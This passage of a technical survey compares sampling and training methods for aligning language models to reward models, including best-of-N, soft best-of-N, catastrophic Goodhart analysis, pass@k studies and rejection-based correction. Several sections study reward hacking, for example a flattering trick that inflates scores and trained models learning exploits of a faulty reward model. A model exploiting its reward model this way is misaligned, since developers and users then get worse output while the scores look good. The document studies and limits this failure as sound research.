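|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Pessimism | 0.87 ± 0.94 | 5.61 ± 0.92 | 12.03 ± 0.90 | 12.44 ± 0.88 |
| | Best-of-8,192 | −5.61 ± 1.13 | 4.10 ± 1.08 | 12.12 ± 0.95 | 13.12 ± 0.96 |
| MMLU | Pessimism | −0.71 ± 4.76 | 14.29 ± 5.24 | 24.48 ± 5.55 | 21.12 ± 5.58 |
| | Best-of-8,192 | −5.61 ± 5.50 | 7.57 ± 6.05 | 25.41 ± 6.10 | 16.20 ± 6.42 |
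| MATH | Pessimism | 3.41 ± 3.84 | 18.36 ± 4.02 | 41.47 ± 4.30 | 26.72 ± 3.98 |
| | Best-of-8,192 | 3.32 ± 3.98 | 15.36 ± 4.27 | 41.74 ± 4.35 | 21.72 ± 4.19 |

On GSM8K, pessimism avoids a clear loss with the weakest reward model, OASST, but has no advantage with the largest, Armo. It scores higher than best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons, although the ranges overlap in all except OASST on GSM8K. The comparisons also favour pessimism, because they use the best β for each case but a fixed N of 8,192 for best-of-N. A developer who stopped best-of-N near its peak would have seen a smaller difference.

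Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because these tasks have right and wrong answers, so that C equals M and best-of-N is close to optimal. But best-of-N is only guaranteed to be close to optimal when N is well chosen, and at N = 8,192 the rising term in the bound is 90 times ε. Best-of-N may instead do well with the stronger reward models because their highest scores contain few serious errors, which isn't something a mean square can show. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism to best-of-N to reduce reward hacking, another name for overoptimisation.

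### Smoothing the choice

Soft best-of-N can limit the damage by choosing among the N draws at random. In the opening example, soft best-of-1,000 at β = 1 returns the bad response about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for ordinary best-of-1,000. At β = 0.5 it hardly helps, returning the bad response 61 per cent of the time. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the output converges to the target π* as N grows, so the method also can't protect against errors in the target itself. With enough draws at β = 0.5, it returns the bad response 96 per cent of the time.

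Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of soft best-of-N relative to the best possible true reward. Written with β as the temperature, the bound is

√ε_β ( √C_r + √C_r* ) + 2 R_max √( ½ log(1 + (C_r − 1)/N) ) + β log C_r*

C_r is one divided by the reference model's probability of producing the response the reward model scores highest, and C_r* is the same quantity for the truly best response. The error measure ε_β is close to the mean squared error when β is large and approaches the square of the largest error as β approaches zero. Lowering β therefore raises the first term of the bound and shrinks the last, so an intermediate value can give the lowest bound. For ordinary best-of-N, the last term disappears and the first uses the largest error.

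This bound levels off as N grows, while the one from Huang and colleagues keeps rising. The two are consistent, because once N is very large, best-of-N always returns the response the reward model scores highest and can't get any worse. But the new bound can be very loose. In the opening example, its first term exceeds 150 points, although the scores differ by only 5. A smaller upper bound for soft best-of-N also doesn't prove that it performs better. The experiment with Olmo-2 gives more direct evidence, because smoothing reduced the decline at large N with the weak reward model.

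### Choosing N

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares overoptimisation to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, just as the reward model has often overestimated the quality of the highest-scoring response. The overestimate is likely to be larger when there are more bidders or responses.

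HedgeTune is an algorithm for finding the hacking threshold, the value of N beyond which true reward falls. It uses a set of proxy and true rewards to find the best N, or the best β for soft best-of-N. According to a theorem in the paper that introduced it, true reward either always moves in one direction as N grows or has a single turning point. If so, a developer can raise N until quality starts to fall and stop there.

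The theorem claims too much, because it allows the true reward to be any bounded, non-negative function. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one response in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 5 points to its score whatever its quality. A flattering opening sentence might be such a trick. The mean quality of best-of-N is then:

| N | 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
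| Mean quality | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Quality falls once the draws are likely to include a response with the trick, because that response gets the highest score even if it is mediocre. Quality rises again when the draws include enough such responses for the best of them to be good. Quality has a single peak as N grows if average quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls after it, which may be common. Anyone looking for the threshold should still test values of N well beyond the first decline.

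Rare errors are also hard to find in advance. If a developer measures the true quality of 200 responses, the bad response from the opening example is missing from the sample 82 per cent of the time. A larger N would then look safe.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which sets N to 1 plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its output distribution nearly matches π*. When both have the same mean reward, their KL divergences from the reference model differ by at most 0.007 nats.

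The exponential target is vulnerable because it relies on the size of score differences. Training on quantiles instead of raw scores also removes much of this weakness. Quantiles are evenly distributed, so a response that leads by 5 points counts as only slightly better than the next one down. If the ordinary responses in the opening example had distinct scores, the target for quantile rewards at β = 0.1 would return the bad response 1 per cent of the time, the same as best-of-10.

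### Heavy-tailed errors

The proxy score is V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how often X is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, as a power law such as 1/t³ does. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

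If the proxy score is heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous mean score and almost no KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the probability that a response from the reference model scores above t is 1/t³. A policy could produce scores above a million once in 10,000 responses and otherwise behave like the reference model. This would raise the mean score by at least 100 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with the same KL divergence could raise the mean score by at most 0.08 points. The policy's true quality is almost unchanged, because 9,999 in 10,000 responses are ordinary. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

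No value of β solves this problem when the score is heavy-tailed, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β and π* doesn't exist. Real rewards have a maximum because there are finitely many texts of a given length, but their distribution can be close enough to heavy-tailed to cause the same problem. Bounding the reward prevents this, but may hide real differences between the highest-scoring texts.

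Sampling can also fail when the reward model is wrong. Kwa and colleagues consider a method that keeps only responses whose score exceeds a threshold. If the reward model's error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings mean quality back to that of an unselected response, because the highest scores come from chance errors and carry no information about quality. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, mean quality keeps rising without limit as the threshold rises.

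When errors are independent of quality and Z is finite, the exponential target reweights quality exactly as it would if there were no errors, because exp((V + X)/β) equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). In the example with the trick, the target at β = 0.05 has a mean quality of 0.95 with or without the trick, while best-of-1,000 falls to 0.74. Nearly every response from the target contains the trick, but the trick itself does no harm. However, exact sampling would need about 20,000 draws per response, and best-of-30 reaches the same quality.

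To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses generated by Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one for 1 per cent of responses would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the mean score by less than 0.03 points, so it wasn't a useful exploit. Both models date from before 2025, and the search could have missed sequences with extreme scores.

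Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation, which reward model errors should not cause if they are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are related, because the features that a reward model overrates also tend to make a response worse. They acknowledge that heavier-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models could also explain the result.

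### Which route fails sooner

Exact rejection sampling takes M draws per answer on average, and it makes the highest-scoring response M times as likely as it was under the original model. M therefore determines both the compute per answer and how much a single faulty top score can raise the probability of a bad response. Similarly, best-of-N takes N draws and can multiply a response's probability by at most N. A developer limited to 16 draws per answer will return a mistake that the original model makes once in 1,000 responses at most 1.6 per cent of the time, however wrong its score is.

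Once a model has learned π*, it needs only one draw per answer, however large M is, and several rounds of training can reach a large M with far fewer samples than direct sampling would take. Training also has more chances to find a mistake in the reward model. With 64 draws for each of 100,000 prompts, an exploit that appears once in 1,000 responses will appear about 6,400 times in the data, each time with a very high score. If the same kind of exploit works on many prompts, the model can learn to use it generally.

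When rare, bad responses get large undeserved scores, exponential targets and models trained to match them fail sooner than best-of-N with a modest N. Best-of-N can fail first when the errors are unrelated to quality and limited in size, as with the harmless trick.

Sampling is not always the better choice, because reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality than best-of-N did in experiments by Gao and colleagues. To benefit from this, a developer needs regular, independent measurements of quality that show when to stop training. Without them, best-of-N with a modest N is safer, because it limits optimization against the reward model even if the model's scores are wrong by an unknown amount.

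## How trained models depart from the target, and correction by rejection

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, and the target π* gives each a probability of 0.5. The reference model gives each good answer 0.05 and bad answers the other 0.90. After training, the model gives the good answers 0.99 and 0.01. The chance that a single sample is good rises from 0.10 to 1, but the trained model is a worse proposal for exact rejection sampling. The average number of draws per exact sample is M, the largest ratio of target to proposal probability, which rises from 0.5/0.05 = 10 to 0.5/0.01 = 50.

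The neglected answer also matters to someone who needs only one success across several attempts. Suppose the two answers are approaches to a class of problems, and each works on a different half of them. In one attempt, the trained model solves 50 per cent of the problems and the reference model solves 5 per cent. The reference model catches up by 17 attempts, and with 50 attempts it solves 92 per cent while the trained model solves 70 per cent, which can happen even with a perfect reward model.

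### Why training misses the target

A model with limited capacity can't represent every distribution, and the errors it makes depend on the divergence it minimises. For example, the target might be "New York" half of the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, while a crude model has to choose the two words independently. Minimising the forward KL makes both options for each word equally likely, so half of the answers are "New Angeles" or "Los York". Minimising the reverse KL gives the same city every time. Real language models choose the second word based on the first, so they don't have this particular limit, but one set of parameters still has to serve every prompt. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that a sufficiently flexible, fully trained model reaches the same distribution with either divergence.

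Training rarely continues until the model reaches the target distribution, and a partly trained model can favour one correct answer over another more strongly than the target does. Suppose a model has one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities. It starts with two correct answers at 0.06 and 0.03 and a wrong one at 0.91, and both correct answers earn a reward of 1. The policy gradient raises each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the more common answer gains faster and its lead compounds. Without a KL penalty, the odds between the two correct answers go from 2 to 1 at the start to 3.9 to 1 when the pass rate reaches 50 per cent, and 28 to 1 when it reaches 99 per cent. The calculation includes no sampling noise, so the shift comes from the gradient updates alone. A KL penalty would eventually bring the odds back to 2 to 1, but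 a developer who stops when the reward levels off may keep a model that still favours the more common answer too strongly.

The pull toward the reference model is also weak at the usual settings. Kruszewski and colleagues show that for a pass/fail reward, the part of the gradient that raises the pass rate grows as 1/β, while the part that preserves the reference model's proportions doesn't. At β = 0, only the reward term remains in the gradient.

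No amount of training can make a model match some targets exactly. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) start with the simple case of a model that must never write the word "bad". Fine-tuning on texts without the word makes it rarer but never impossible, because the function that produces next-token probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Blocking the word at each step does make it impossible, but distorts the relative probabilities of the remaining texts. Suppose a model starts a review with "The" or "A" equally often, and writes "bad" next 90 per cent of the time after "The" and 10 per cent of the time after "A". Of its reviews that avoid the word, 90 per cent start with "A". When the word is blocked, only 50 per cent do, because the model chooses the opening before the block has any effect.

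They then prove that no general solution exists, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP (that some puzzles are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check). The proof uses a model that writes such a puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and a test that accepts only valid solutions. The hard target then contains exactly the puzzles that have a solution. A language model that matched this target perfectly would give a puzzle a probability above zero exactly when the puzzle was solvable. Computing that probability is fast, so anyone could quickly find out whether a puzzle was solvable, which would contradict the conjecture.

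The theorem concerns exact matches in a contrived case and does not establish how closely training can approximate more ordinary targets. Even in the contrived case, sampling from the original model until a response passes produces exactly the target distribution, although it may take an enormous number of draws.

### When the target itself is narrow

Matching the target perfectly doesn't bring variety if the target has none. GX-Chen and colleagues, who wrote *Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a measure of how sharp common settings are. With β = 0.001, a response that scores 0.1 higher than an equally likely alternative becomes about 10^43 times more probable. Two responses with different rewards are equally likely under the target at only one value of β, namely

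β = ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) / ( log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) )

In their example, a common response has a score of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, while a rarer one has a score of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula puts the switch in preference at β = 0.13, and in their simulation it occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Adjusting β therefore mostly changes which response dominates.

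*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict this. Its proof correctly shows that every response the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero, but a response with a probability of 10^−43 meets that condition and would never be seen in practice.

The same sharpening can nearly eliminate answers preferred by a minority of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives the two equal probability. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's reward is higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41. The target returns A 60 per cent of the time at β = 1, matching the population, but 98 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues named this preference collapse in 2024 and proposed replacing the KL penalty with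 a bonus for spreading probability across answers. With a weight of 1, this bonus makes the target proportional to exp(r), which gives a 60 to 40 split regardless of the reference model's probabilities.

Reversing the penalty to KL(π_ref, π) is a less reliable remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum as β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the four-response example at β = 1, this gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.16, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.56. The top response, D, now makes up more than half of the output, and the worst, A, is more common than the second best. They also prove that the gradient of this objective is not a forward KL gradient towards any fixed target, so the forward KL's reputation for preserving variety doesn't apply to it.

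The theory was tested on a language model by training Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. This result supports the paper's title less well than it seems to, because with equal rewards the target keeps the base model's odds between 1 and 2 at every β. A run that had reached its target would still produce both numbers, unless the base model almost never wrote one of them. The runs probably collapsed further than their target, as in the calculation with two correct answers.

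Their remedy, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the target itself has more variety. In each batch it takes the responses that score at least τ and picks the one, z, that is most likely under the reference model. Every response y that scores at least τ then gets the reward

r(z) + β log[ π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ]

Substituting this into the formula for π* gives all of them the same probability, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β)/Z. On the integer task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B on creative questions, judged by a separate reward model. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO, and the two MARA rows differ in the direction of the KL penalty.

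| | Reward from the separate judge | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 ± 0.25 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 ± 0.25 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 ± 0.24 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 ± 0.23 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 ± 0.26 | 0.193 |

MARA improves quality more clearly than it improves variety, and every trained model has less semantic diversity than the base model. Under π*, the reference model's low probability for a strange text reduces the chance of producing it, even when the reward model overrates it. MARA removes this safeguard for every text above the threshold.

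*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing rewards by outcome probabilities, which has a similar effect. With this change, an added KL penalty only sets the balance between probabilities proportional to reward and those of the reference model.

### Pass rates over many attempts

The most widely discussed evidence of lost variety comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier. They mainly tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B, all from 2024, on six mathematics benchmarks, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also ran tests on programming and visual reasoning.

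Trained models did better at small k, but base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model hadn't, but failed on four that the base model had solved.

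A model can guess the correct final number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model gave at least one valid argument for five of six problems (leaving out an ambiguous case), and the trained model did so for four of six.

In a controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows percentages.

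| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produce most of the gain in pass@1 on the test problems and lower pass@256 by less than one point. The last 150 steps raise pass@1 by another 1.2 points but lower pass@256 by 2.7 points. Over the whole run, the number of test problems the model solves at least once in 256 samples falls by about 43.

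No target of the form π* could cause this decline. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the exponential target multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β) on every problem, and the hard target always passes. A model that matched either would have a higher pass@k than the base model at every k. Matching a narrow target could make a model's correct answers all look alike without lowering pass@k, so a fall in pass@256 means the model has departed from the target. Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, so failure to generalise doesn't fully explain the departure.

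A likely contributor is the use of only eight responses per problem. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it within 256 attempts, but only an 8 per cent chance within a batch of eight. When a batch contains no success, GRPO gets no signal from that problem, while updates for easier problems keep changing the parameters needed to solve it. Raising the number of responses to 32 improved pass@k slightly, although that run was shorter and the base model still overtook the trained one.

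The evidence was against two simpler explanations, lower entropy and the lack of a KL penalty. Training had lowered the entropy of the model's output, so Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still performed better. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

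The paper overstates how consistent the reversal is. It compares six models given similar training, each with a different algorithm. At k = 256, three of them solved about as many test problems as the base model or slightly more (69.2, 69.2 and 69.7 per cent, against 69.1). All six beat the base model on MATH-500, though nearly every problem in that set is solvable in 256 attempts. The losses are clearest after long training on a fixed set of problems.

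*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the broader conclusion that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base. A curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty, could plausibly do this, because learning from easier problems can raise the pass rate on hard ones enough for successes to appear in the batch. Yue and colleagues had themselves left open whether further scaling would let trained models overtake the base.

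By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, beat its own base model at every k. But distillation into a smaller model can also make good answers much rarer, and then the order of distillation and reward training matters. Suppose a large model gives the one good answer a probability of 0.05 and a small copy gives it 0.0005. Finding the answer takes 20 draws on average from the large model and 2,000 from the copy. Training the large model for reward before distilling it makes the answer common while it is still easy to find, so the small model is more likely to learn it.

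### Choosing the divergence for Lean proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues tested whether a different divergence keeps more of the base model's solutions. Their method, α-DPG, aims at the hard target and weights each response by

( π*(y|x) / π_θ(y|x) )^(1−α) − 1

Setting α = 0 gives the forward KL, and the divergence approaches the reverse KL as α approaches 1. The table shows the weights for a wrong proof, a correct proof that the model produces twice as often as it should, and a correct proof that it has almost stopped producing.

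| Target ÷ model | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.41 | −0.29 | −0.001 |
| 49 | +48 | +17.5 | +6 | +0.004 |

At α = 0.999, all correct proofs get nearly the same weight, as in REINFORCE, so a proof the model produces too rarely has no advantage over a common one. At low α, such a proof gets a much larger weight. These rare, large weights make training unstable, so Kruszewski and colleagues cap them at 10.

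The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes Lean proofs on 10,000 solvable theorems and tested it on 200 more. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 proofs. The GRPO model scored well above the base model at pass@1, but the base model overtook it at pass@16. With α = 0.25, the trained model beat the base model at every number of attempts and had the highest pass@256 of all the methods. With α of 0.995 or more, pass@1 matched that of reinforcement learning and coverage was typically somewhat better, but no setting was best on both pass@1 and coverage.

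Training with GRPO or α = 0.999 made many theorems of medium difficulty easy, but made others, mostly hard ones, unsolvable within 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, fewer theorems became easier and only three became unsolvable. On one theorem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the target is sound and that the divergence causes the loss of diversity, while GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target. The falling pass rates support Kruszewski and colleagues on coverage. But their experiment doesn't isolate the divergence, because the standard GRPO run had no KL penalty and so maximised expected reward, which has no unique target. A GRPO run with a strong penalty (β = 0.1) kept far more of the hard theorems; it also lost only three. Yue and colleagues found the opposite with a penalty a hundred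 times weaker, which may explain the difference.

Changing α affects both the best distribution that a limited model can reach and the path that training takes towards it. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest that future work could separate these effects by raising α gradually during training. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the difference would come from the path. The evidence so far comes from one task and one base model, and the test set has 200 theorems, so a difference of 1.5 percentage points is three theorems.

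### Rejecting what the trained model gets wrong

If a trained model still produces some failing responses, a developer can discard them when the model is in use. GUARD, the method of Kim, Thonet and colleagues, trains a model towards the hard target and then samples from it until a response passes the test. This ensures that every output passes, which training alone can't guarantee. The outputs follow the trained model's distribution conditioned on passing, which differs from π* if training has changed the relative probabilities of passing responses.

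The trade-off follows from the split of the forward KL that the GPT-2 experiments illustrated. Let g be the distribution of GUARD's output and AR the trained model's acceptance rate. Then

KL(π*, π_θ) = KL(π*, g) − log AR

This holds because g(y) = π_θ(y)/AR for every passing response, so log(π*/π_θ) = log(π*/g) − log AR. The first term measures the distortion that remains after filtering, and the second measures the draws that filtering wastes. Reducing the forward KL limits both.

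In the example with two good answers, the identity also shows that the forward KL doesn't measure how many draws exact sampling needs. The reference model is log 10, or 2.30 nats, from the target. All of that comes from wasted draws, because its passing answers already have the right proportions. The trained model is 1.61 nats from the target, and all of that comes from distortion. Training reduced the forward KL but increased the draws needed for exact sampling from 10 to 50.

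Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two tasks. Gemma-2B had to write texts of 30 tokens containing the word "amazing", and a GPT-2 model had to give stories with negative openings a very positive last sentence. They trained the proposals with DPG, starting from a model prompted to meet the requirement, so that early batches contained enough passing texts.

| | "Amazing" | Positive ending |
|---|---|---|
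| Acceptance rate, original model | 0.0023 | 0.005 |
| Acceptance rate, trained model | 0.416 | 0.306 |
| Draws per accepted text, original model | 435 | 200 |
| Draws per accepted text, trained model | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The "amazing" model used 800,000 training samples. Each accepted text then takes about 432 fewer draws, so the draws saved match the training samples after about 1,850 texts, not counting the compute for gradient steps. Because texts rarely meet the requirement, training is worthwhile even for a modest number of outputs.

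The filtered texts also stayed varied. The table compares samples of "amazing" texts by how many word sequences they share and how similar their meanings are, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| Source of passing texts | Shared two-word sequences | Shared five-word sequences | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (exact target) | 0.315 | 0.032 | 0.365 |
| Trained with DPG | 0.342 | 0.040 | 0.372 |
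| Instruction in the prompt only | 0.438 | 0.156 | 0.488 |

Prompting the model to include "amazing" needs no training and raises the acceptance rate, but it makes the output less varied and tends to put the word near the start. Fine-tuning on filtered samples from the original model, with the same number of draws, did worse than DPG on acceptance rate and closeness to the target because so few samples passed the filter. The experiments used small models and simple tests. GUARD guarantees only that outputs pass the test, so any harmful text that a faulty safety filter accepts will get through.

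### Restoring the right proportions

*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, by Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, introduced a capped method called quasi rejection sampling, which can correct the proportions as well as the failures. When the trained model is the proposal, the method requires each response's probability under both the reference model and the trained model. The resulting distribution's total variation distance from the target is at most the target probability of the responses whose ratio π*/π_θ exceeds the limit set by the user.

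The two-answer example shows the price of each improvement.

| Proposal | Limit on the ratio | Acceptance rate | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, no rejection | – | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| Trained model | 10 | 6% | 83% | 17% |
| Trained model | 50 | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| Reference model | 10 | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Drawing from the trained model is better for a user who can accept a lopsided mixture, while the reference model is better for sampling the exact target. A developer who doesn't know which case applies can draw half of the candidates from each model. This combined proposal gives every response at least half its probability under the reference model, so M is at most twice the reference model's value. In this example, M is 16.7 for the combined proposal.

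Eikema and colleagues ran the method on a GPT-2 model that writes biographies. The target required every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women. The proposal was a model that Khalifa and colleagues had trained with DPG.

| | About scientists | About women |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Trained with DPG | 69.0% | 27.3% |
| Trained model, accepting 1 in 10 | 99.7% | 44.8% |
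| Trained model, accepting 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 49.5% |

Accepting one draw in ten from the trained model fixes most of what training missed, although the total variation distance from the target is still 0.27. Getting close to the target takes 1,000 draws per accepted sample. The original model would be a better proposal here, because exact rejection sampling from it would take only about 360. Female scientists are the subject of 0.14 per cent of the original model's biographies and 50 per cent of the target's, an increase by a factor of about 360. The share about male scientists rises by a factor of only about 30. Within each group, the probability of every biography rises by the same factor, so M is about 360.

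The original GPT-2 mentions "Wikileaks" in about one of every 10,000 texts. Of the proposals Eikema and colleagues tried for sampling such texts, the DPG model was the best. It came very close to the target at a much higher acceptance rate than plain filtering, and did better than prompts such as "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:". They estimated closeness from one million draws, so the estimates are rough at the lowest acceptance rates they tested, around one in 100,000, where only about ten draws would be accepted.

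Random-walk methods can also reach the exact target. The simplest draws a new response at each step and randomly either moves to it or keeps the current one. Kim and colleagues found that it converged very slowly, and each move takes at least as much computation as a full run of GUARD. Successive outputs are also often identical, while rejection sampling gives independent ones.

### Steering unfinished responses

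Rejection sampling generates a whole response before discarding it, even when the mistake is in the first line. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo corrects the sample while the responses are still being written. It keeps many partial responses at once and, at intervals, uses a learned function called the "twist" to estimate ψ for each one, where ψ is the average of exp(r/β) over possible completions. It then resamples the partial responses at random, with probabilities proportional to the factor by which each estimate has changed since the last check, so promising responses tend to be copied and others dropped.

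Suppose, as in the earlier example, a model starts half of its proofs by induction and half by contradiction. Of these, 30 per cent of the induction proofs and 10 per cent of the contradiction proofs pass. Resampling 1,000 partial proofs in proportion to ψ changes the split from 500 of each kind to 750 by induction and 250 by contradiction. When the model finishes them, 225 induction proofs and 25 contradiction proofs pass, a total of 250, compared with 200 without resampling. But 90 per cent of the passing proofs now use induction, compared with 75 per cent in the target. To correct this, each passing proof's weight must be divided by the value of ψ used to resample it. The total weights are then 225/0.3 = 750 for induction and 25/0.1 = 250 for contradiction, which matches the target's proportions.

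Because of this correction, a poor estimate of ψ makes the method less efficient but doesn't change what it converges to as the number of partial responses grows. The cascade reward sampling described earlier has no such correction. A trained model can write the partial responses if each weight is multiplied by the ratio of the reference model's probability to the trained model's. With few partial responses, though, repeated copying leaves many that share the same opening, and a good answer with an unpromising start may be dropped early. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) combines weights with rejection for a related task, enforcing constraints on generated text.

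Guided speculative inference, a method from 2025, saves work by letting a small model write the candidates. If π_S is the small model and π_ref the large one, then

π_ref(y|x) exp( r/β ) = π_S(y|x) exp( ( r + β log[ π_ref(y|x)/π_S(y|x) ] ) / β )

so drawing from the small model and adding the log-ratio to the reward leads to the large model's target. The small model drafts several versions of the next step, the large model computes their probabilities (which is much faster than writing them), and soft best-of-N chooses among them using the adjusted reward. If the adjusted reward of the chosen step is too low, the large model writes the step itself.

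Suppose β = 1 and one draft step has a reward of 1, with a probability of 0.4 under the small model and 0.1 under the large one. Its adjusted reward is 1 + log 0.25, or −0.39, because the small model writes it four times as often as the large model would. Another step has a reward of 0, with a probability of 0.1 under the small model and 0.2 under the large one, so its adjusted reward is +0.69. With enough drafts, the more rewarding step is still chosen 1.36 times as often as the other, which matches the odds in the large model's target. The fallback protects quality when the drafts are poor, but it changes the distribution. The number of drafts needed now depends on how well the small model covers the large model's target, and a good step that the small model almost never writes is as hard to recover as the neglected answer in the two-answer example.
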